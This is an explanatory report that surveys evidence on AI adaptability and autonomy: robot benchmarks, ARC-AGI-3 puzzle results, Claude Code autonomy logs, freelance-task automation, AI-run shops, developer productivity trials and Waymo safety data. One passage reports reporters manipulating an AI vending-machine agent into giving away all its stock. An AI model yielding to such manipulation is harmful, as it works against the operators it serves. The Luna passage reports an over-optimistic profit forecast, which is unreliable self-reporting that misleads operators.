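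The robot adapted to the coffee machine if its engineers finished their work before they knew about the machine, but not if they watched the robot fail and then rewrote its instructions, because then the engineers did the adapting. The difference matters to anyone who plans to put a robot where no engineer is watching. Learning on the job also creates a safety risk, because the system in use may no longer behave like the one its developer tested.

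### Robot models in altered scenes

A VLA usually has fixed weights and keeps no notes, so how well it handles new surroundings depends on how broad its training was. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, was for years a poor test of that breadth because its test scenes look much like the training demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which alters the tasks, concluded that scores above 90% on the original come largely from memorizing the training data.

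*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one factor at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 of these variants. The official rules allow training only on the standard demonstrations, and the robot gets one attempt at each variant. The test measures robustness because the robot cannot learn from a failure.

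OpenVLA is an open-source VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version of it fine-tuned with an improved method. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a newer world action model, the same type of model as Dream-1.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
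| All seven kinds of change | 15.6% | 69.6% | 87.8% |

ΔWAM succeeds 98.2% of the time in unaltered scenes. Its success rate falls by about ten percentage points overall when scenes are changed, and by 37 points when the camera moves. Its best competitor does better with a moved camera, at about 76%. The progress since 2025 is large, but developers now know which seven kinds of change to prepare for, so a kind outside those seven would be a harder test.

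Moving the camera leaves the arm and the objects where they were, so the correct movement doesn't change. A robot that replayed a memorized movement would do as well as before. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that the performance of a model trained from the usual viewpoint fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved, so the model was clearly using the image. It had apparently learned which movement goes with an object at a given place in the picture, instead of working out where the object is in relation to the arm.

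Moving the objects can show whether a robot model is only replaying memorized movements, because a replayed movement would reach for where the object used to be. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 74.2% of scenes with altered layouts, which suggests it wasn't only replaying movements. However, some of those scenes only add distracting objects, and a replayed movement could still succeed in them.

Scores on reworded instructions are harder to interpret because a model that ignores the instruction and infers the task from the scene will do equally well however the request is phrased. One group of LIBERO tasks keeps the scene the same and varies only the goal, so the scene gives much less indication of the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 53.2% of the reworded instructions in that group, compared with 99.0% in the group where the objects differ from task to task. The gap is consistent with a model that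 relies heavily on the scene, though rewording may simply be more confusing when several goals are possible.

Comparing raw scores after a change can also mislead, because a model that started with a higher score can lose more points. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) therefore compares each model with its own score in the unaltered scenes, using the same harness. Lassiter and Bent's robustness formula does much the same. For a moved camera, it gives 0.18 for the model that fell to 16.8% and 0.62 for ΔWAM.

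Engineers can recover most of the success lost when a camera is moved. In the cross-view study, training on a mixture of viewpoints raised success with a moved camera from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered it from 91.1% to 78.7% with the ordinary one. The researchers then rendered the same moments from pairs of viewpoints and trained the model to produce consistent movements for both. That version reached 87.2% with a moved camera and 94.2% with the ordinary one. In the group of viewpoints that had been hardest, success rose from 1.1% to 81.9%.

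People made the robot much more dependable by finding the weakness, making new data and retraining the model. The robot did none of the adapting itself, and people may have to repeat the process if someone mounts the camera in a position the new data doesn't cover.

### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning during a task more directly. Each of its games shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the colors represent, what the keys do or how to win. It has to find out by acting, then use what it has learned on later levels, which combine rules from earlier ones.

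The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Nothing in the games moves between turns, however long a model computes.

The score for each level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is a human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a system at five times the human figure to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and a cap stops great efficiency on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones. Suppose a system completes only the first three levels and takes twice the human number of actions on each. Its score for the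 game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%.

The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who didn't complete the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a system can score well below 100% and still beat most people.

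An action is anything that changes the game, so reasoning, running code and rehearsing a plan don't count. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much time or computing it uses to learn from that experience.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results for both kinds of harness. Standard is the plain one, and the Provider Adapter uses the memory features a model's developer designed for it. These scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

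| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | — |

This is the strongest evidence of progress in adaptability among the experiments on language models. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected even systems that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid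 its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

How GPT-6 Astra retained what it learned mattered more than how long it reasoned. With the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

Oddly, the model scored 35.2% on Standard with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort. This may be because the harness carries visible replies forward but discards private reasoning, so a model that works everything out in its reply keeps more of what it has learned.

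GPT-6 Astra took unusually dense notes, inventing a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In another harness, people had supplied a place to write and run code, but the model worked out what the game required and built tools as it played. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

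The sudden rise could also have come from training on similar games, which developers can generate by the thousands. A model trained this way would have less to learn during the test. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so practice on imitations should help less. Such practice could still teach a model general habits that the test is supposed to check for, such as trying every key once.

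### Harnesses that people build for the games

Unlike the Provider Adapter, some harnesses contain strategies that people devised for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores mix the model's learning with the engineers'.

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI's engineers turned on its usual memory settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.35% with the same model. Its harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. When a prediction is wrong, the model revises the rules.

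The weights were the same throughout, so the official score greatly understated the model's ability. But some of Schema's advantage comes from extra attempts. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. They also used the public games, which anyone can study. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

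An earlier experiment suggests that such engineering can transfer poorly. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The engineers' strategy happened to suit the first game, and Opus 4.6 couldn't come up with a different one for the second.

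Contestants in the 2026 ARC Prize competition had to work offline with limited hardware, which makes their methods easier to inspect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then writes files listing the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts worth using again. These files remain available when its context fills up, and the agent is not trained on the test games.

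Engineers had beforehand compressed the model to fit the hardware, adapted the software that runs it, and trained one version further on recordings of agents at work. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many such choices. The agent learned each game's rules using an efficient method the engineers had given it for learning rules of that kind.

These games are still a narrow sample of unfamiliar situations. Their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A kitchen robot, for example, has to cope with slippery plates and people who move things.

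### Five practice sessions for a humanoid

AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which Artificial Analysis previewed on November 25, applies a similar idea to a simulated robot. A language model in a coding-agent harness controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. The testers then keep only the files the model has written, which may contain notes, code and reusable skills.

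Ten scored episodes follow, with new rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each starts with a fresh copy of the practice files, so anything the model learns in one scored episode is lost before the next. This rules out further training and limits in-context learning to a single episode. Because the task details change, memorized answers such as a record of an old piano melody are useless, but a program for pressing any key will still help with a new melody.

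An episode earns 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress. The three best models were:

| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The averages somewhat overstate how dependable the models are, because these three earned about a quarter of the points even in episodes they failed.

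Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model reached the goal in every walking episode without moving a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. The other six tasks were making a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading laundry, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the machine.

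The pattern suggests that notes can preserve a method only after an agent has found one. Five episodes were evidently too few for any model to discover how to get limp cloth into a drum with these hands. In the piano and abacus tasks, the models already had relevant knowledge, so they mainly needed to learn how to press a key or slide a bead.

Measuring how much practice helped requires comparing the model's score after practice with its score in the same ten scenes when it starts with empty files. Giving a model the files that another model wrote would also separate good note-taking from skill at following notes. Anthropic's walking experiments are a reason not to assume a large effect, because repeated runs helped in a short hallway but not on a harder course.

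The walking scores also need careful interpretation because a ready-made low-level controller is probably moving the legs. No model in Anthropic's tests could even make this type of humanoid stand up by controlling its joints.

### Remembering a kitchen

Stored experience can also be a record of places. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 robot in a kitchen the system had not seen before. The harness saves images from the robot's camera and records where things are, and the model calls on a library of skills such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. When someone said they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of the robot's view, the system found it using the saved images.

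Nobody trained the system on that kitchen, so it learned the room for itself. But engineers supplied its skills, and it can't add new ones by remembering more. It could remember where the medicine is and still be unable to open a childproof cap if no skill in its library can do that.

A robot generally needs further training to learn a new movement, and language models can do some of the engineers' work in that training. *AURA* (2025) describes agents that search a database of earlier training runs for relevant files, then write a plan for teaching a simulated robot in stages. Software checks the plan for errors before training starts. The results of each round go back into the database and inform the next. Controllers trained this way worked on several humanoids, including a child-sized one, without further training on the robots themselves. A person still has to ask for the new skill, so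 the robot isn't identifying and correcting its own shortcomings.

### Learning over weeks

Nine hours of puzzle games and five practice episodes are short compared with the working life of a household robot, so these experiments barely test the problems a system would face over weeks. Its notes would go out of date when someone rearranged the cupboards, and two notes might contradict each other. As the files grew, the system would have to search a long input for the relevant line, which is difficult for models when they have to combine several facts.

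Training the weights every night would avoid the search but could damage older skills. This happened on a small scale to the robot model that improved with moved cameras but got worse with the ordinary camera, though its engineers had a test that caught the decline. A robot that retrained itself at home would also need such a test and a way to restore the previous version.

A convincing experiment would put two identical robots in similar homes for a month and erase one robot's memory every night. Engineers could not adjust either robot during that time. If the robot that kept its memory needed less help in the fourth week than in the first, and the other did not, the improvement would have come from what the robot learned. The experiment should also include some jobs that neither robot had done before, because a robot can get better at doing one family's dishes without becoming more adaptable.

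## Software agents in use: logs and field trials

Software agents already do everyday work and their developers log it, while a month-long trial of household robots is still a proposal. Researchers also run field trials of software agents, in which they give the agents paid or commercial work, or compare how fast people work with and without their help.

### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but in the API logs it sees individual tool calls that it can't reliably join into sessions.

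Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. If the agent works on a bug for six minutes and then asks which of two fixes to use, that is a six-minute turn, and the user's answer starts another. An afternoon's work can therefore consist of dozens of short turns.

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable, so the finding that Claude Code works alone for longer applies to at most about one turn in a hundred.

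By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. That is plausible, though Anthropic notes that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

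The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users kept using the product. The sample included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it well before their 750th session.

In the logs, the agent also often stops without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The logs cover real users, while most tests of incomplete requests use simulated ones, but they don't show how often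 the agent failed to ask when it should have.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

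A rate of 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. These are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, but if they were spread at random, an agent making 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it, so the rate could rise as agents move into other fields.

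### Could agents do more than people let them?

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It argues this partly because the longest turns lengthened steadily and did not jump with each new model, as they should have if better models were the only cause. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs that existing models could already do.

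The smoothness is weak evidence, because the chart shows a seven-day rolling average and users may not all switch models on release day. Either would make a sudden improvement look gradual. The longest turns also became shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, turns lengthened again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests better models matter.

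A change in users could easily move the 99.9th percentile, because so few turns determine it. Suppose 0.05% of turns last more than 45 minutes. If that share doubles to 0.1%, the 99.9th percentile becomes 45 minutes, although only one turn in 2,000 is different. A small group of heavy users starting ambitious projects could cause that change even if no one else gave the agent more autonomy.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much work an agent does. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If everything in a 45-minute turn sped up equally, the agent would do the same work with the same freedom in 18 minutes. An agent that gets stuck can have a very long turn and achieve nothing. In 17% of interruptions, users stepped in because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

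Anthropic also compares its logs, in which the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the difference between them is not evidence of unused ability. METR's figure is the time a task would take a person, so an agent might finish a five-hour task within 42 minutes. It also assumes a 50% chance of success, and someone who needs better odds has good reason to check the work sooner.

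The best evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Because the success rate rose, the staff weren't simply neglecting the agent. But the models may also have improved during those months, in which case the earlier ones might have done worse with so little help.

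Anthropic had Claude judge whether those tasks succeeded, how complex they were, whether a human was involved in a tool call and whether the call could be undone. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. In their checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on how often someone was involved during the work, but customers might also review the results afterward, which Anthropic can't see. The turn lengths don't depend on Claude's judgment because the software measures them directly.

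A proper test of the overhang would randomly assign similar jobs to close or light supervision, with the same model, and compare the finished work. Without such an experiment, researchers can link logs to results. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code logs with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic's study is good evidence that experienced users of one coding agent grant it more autonomy, but only suggestive evidence that the agent would do as well if all users did so.

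Later figures mainly show how much people use Claude Code. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Neither study measures how often agents make mistakes or what share of those mistakes people catch.

### Freelance projects with no client to ask

The *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on work that someone has already done for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects range from animated advertisements to architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

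Agents receive the brief and files but no human help, so they can't ask the client to clarify an unclear request. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, its partner on the index. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

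| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The one-project difference between the top two models is not meaningful, but the rise from 6 projects to 51 is far too large to be chance. Better equipment accounts for some of that rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project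 revised it until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. In these tests, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

The index's human judgments are hard to replace with automated ones. An automated judge, tuned to match people's verdicts on older models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. One project called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was malformed, a flaw that anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

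Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. When almost all the work fails, agreement is easy. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

of them. Now that agents pass about a fifth of the projects, a new measurement of agreement would be more informative.

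Models did no worse on index projects that had taken professionals longer, which conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that tasks taking people longer are harder for AI. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, yet it failed nearly four-fifths of the index projects, most of which took professionals far less than a week. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't predict success in other kinds of work.

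Ordinary coding scores are no better a guide. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, but completes only 17.9% of the freelance projects.

The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the programming behind websites), which agents might have done well, because their review platform couldn't display it properly. They also left out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

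### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Andon Labs, the company behind the floor-plan test, has also put agents in charge of whole businesses. One ran a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent's job as ordering stock, setting prices and making a profit. Reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

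In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The founders signed the lease and gave Luna its instructions, as Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* lists the terms as $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

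Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that it also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need, including too many candles. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after opening, the shop was still losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit by the news site SFGate.

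An AI agent running a café in Stockholm has done no better. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in.

People help these agents mostly with physical tasks. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs others responsible for purchasing, logistics and communication with customers. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says the businesses have no human "decision-makers", although people do the manual work and the company has built in protections for these workers. Andon Labs has given the agents a very high level of autonomy even though they have no record of running a profitable shop.

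*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna decided to fire an employee in August. The founders had put Luna in charge of staff, so the decision doesn't look like self-directed action. But it shows that an agent can make a decision with serious consequences for someone without exceeding its limits.

The losses are hard to interpret because many new shops lose money under human managers. Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the company behind it, and some visitors may come to see the AI rather than to shop. A fair comparison would give a human manager a similar shop with the same budget. The vending machine's failure is clear without such a comparison, because no sensible manager would give away all the stock because customers asked for it.

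### Programmers with and without AI

METR's trials test whether AI tools save software developers time. Experienced developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each one, and they record how long each task takes (METR, 2026). The developers choose how to use the tools, so the trials measure a person and an AI system working together.

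In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools aren't useful in general, when its own tests showed models completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Both results can be true because a model in a test only has to satisfy a scoring program, while a developer may have to explain the task, check the result and bring it up to the project's standards. A March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would not be merged into the software.

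METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 others. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. METR still thinks the tools probably sped developers up, and that the trial underestimated the speedup.

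The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out such a task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one of these 20-hour jobs, which AI cuts to two hours. With AI, all ten tasks take 19.1 hours instead of 38, a saving of about 50%. If the developer withholds the long job, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

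Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Recording time became harder because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone directs three agents for an hour, it isn't obvious how much of that hour to count toward each task.

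*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on context, compared with about 6% overall. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers gave an estimate of about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favor a large speedup. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is evidence that they value it, but not of how much time it saves, since METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speedup.

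### Too little freedom or too much

Field evidence and laboratory tests both show that agents are improving. The best score on the freelance projects rose more than eightfold in about a year, and METR first measured a slowdown but later found a probable speedup. The two kinds of evidence differ on how much agents can already do, especially outside software, where laboratory scores suggest far more ability than agents have shown in freelance projects or shops.

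The same difference limits Anthropic's claim of an overhang. Agents on the freelance projects worked without a supervisor and still failed about four times in five. Andon Labs gave its agents control of real businesses, and the shop and café lost money or struggled to cover even the cost of the agent. More freedom alone would not have solved either problem. The overhang is most plausible in programming, where tests and reviews quickly expose many mistakes and where Anthropic gathered most of its evidence. The two mistakes Bradshaw and colleagues describe can therefore occur at the same time with the same model, if programmers approve every harmless command while a shop owner lets it hire and fire staff.

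## Robots and driverless cars in service

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to approve its next move or take the wheel, so it is granted more autonomy than almost any coding agent. Driverless cars have the longest public record of machines working among people without an operator present, because US regulators require companies to report the cars' crashes. That record is strong evidence about safety but shows very little about how much human help the cars need.

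### 271 million miles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading US operator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from about 220 million three months earlier. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
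|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this comes to about 182 crashes with a reported injury, when human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the figure is about three, compared with 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Even if the true rate would produce nine such crashes on average, it would still be 84% below the human rate.

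Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable estimate of their death rate. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, the 271 million miles Waymo has driven would lead to only about three deaths.

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because two human drivers who collide add two vehicles to the human count, while a Waymo that collides with someone else's car adds only one to Waymo's.

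Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after the human rate was raised on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the figure would be 74%. The other two comparisons have no such adjustment, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* applied the same methods to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo researchers led the work, but the data is public, so others can check the calculations.

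Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the drivers now on those streets, but that group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The figures also don't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

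The improvement varies by type of crash. In the latest data, injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, including any in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

### Maps, sensors and generative models

The crash figures describe a whole service, including its maps, sensors, remote staff and rules about where the cars may go. They don't show how much each part contributes, so they can't be credited to progress in language and vision models.

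Generative models were not necessary to get driverless cars onto the road. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before developers began combining language, vision and robot models on a large scale. Its cars measure distances with lidar (laser ranging) and radar, so they don't have to judge depth from camera images alone, which vision-language models still do poorly. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. California also requires separate permits for carrying passengers free of charge and for collecting fares, and the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), was still reviewing and approving Waymo's filings under those rules in August.

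Waymo has since described a large driving model that includes a vision-language component, trained using Google's Gemini and intended for unusual scenes. The crash record doesn't show how much this component has helped. The reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 90% after 127 million miles to 95% after 271 million, but a few more or fewer crashes would change those percentages. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in both March and June. Waymo could measure the component's contribution by replaying the same recorded scenes with it switched on and off and counting the mistakes.

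### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, its software can send a request to a pool of remote staff. Requests range from checking that the cabin is clean to finding a way around a blockage. Someone certified for that kind of request answers a question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool, usually within seconds. The car's software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo describes this process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published by his office (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

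Tesla gives its staff more control than Waymo does. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

The intervention rate, or how often a person has to help, would show how independent the cars are. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose this rate. Waymo called it a trade secret and argued that the number of requests for help is a poor measure of performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before a person answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Markey had also asked what share of requests led to human input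 that changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Human Progress argues that this ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It compares Waymo with the Chinese company Pony.ai, which had one remote operator for every 20 cars in early 2025, and with an older Chinese requirement of one for every three.

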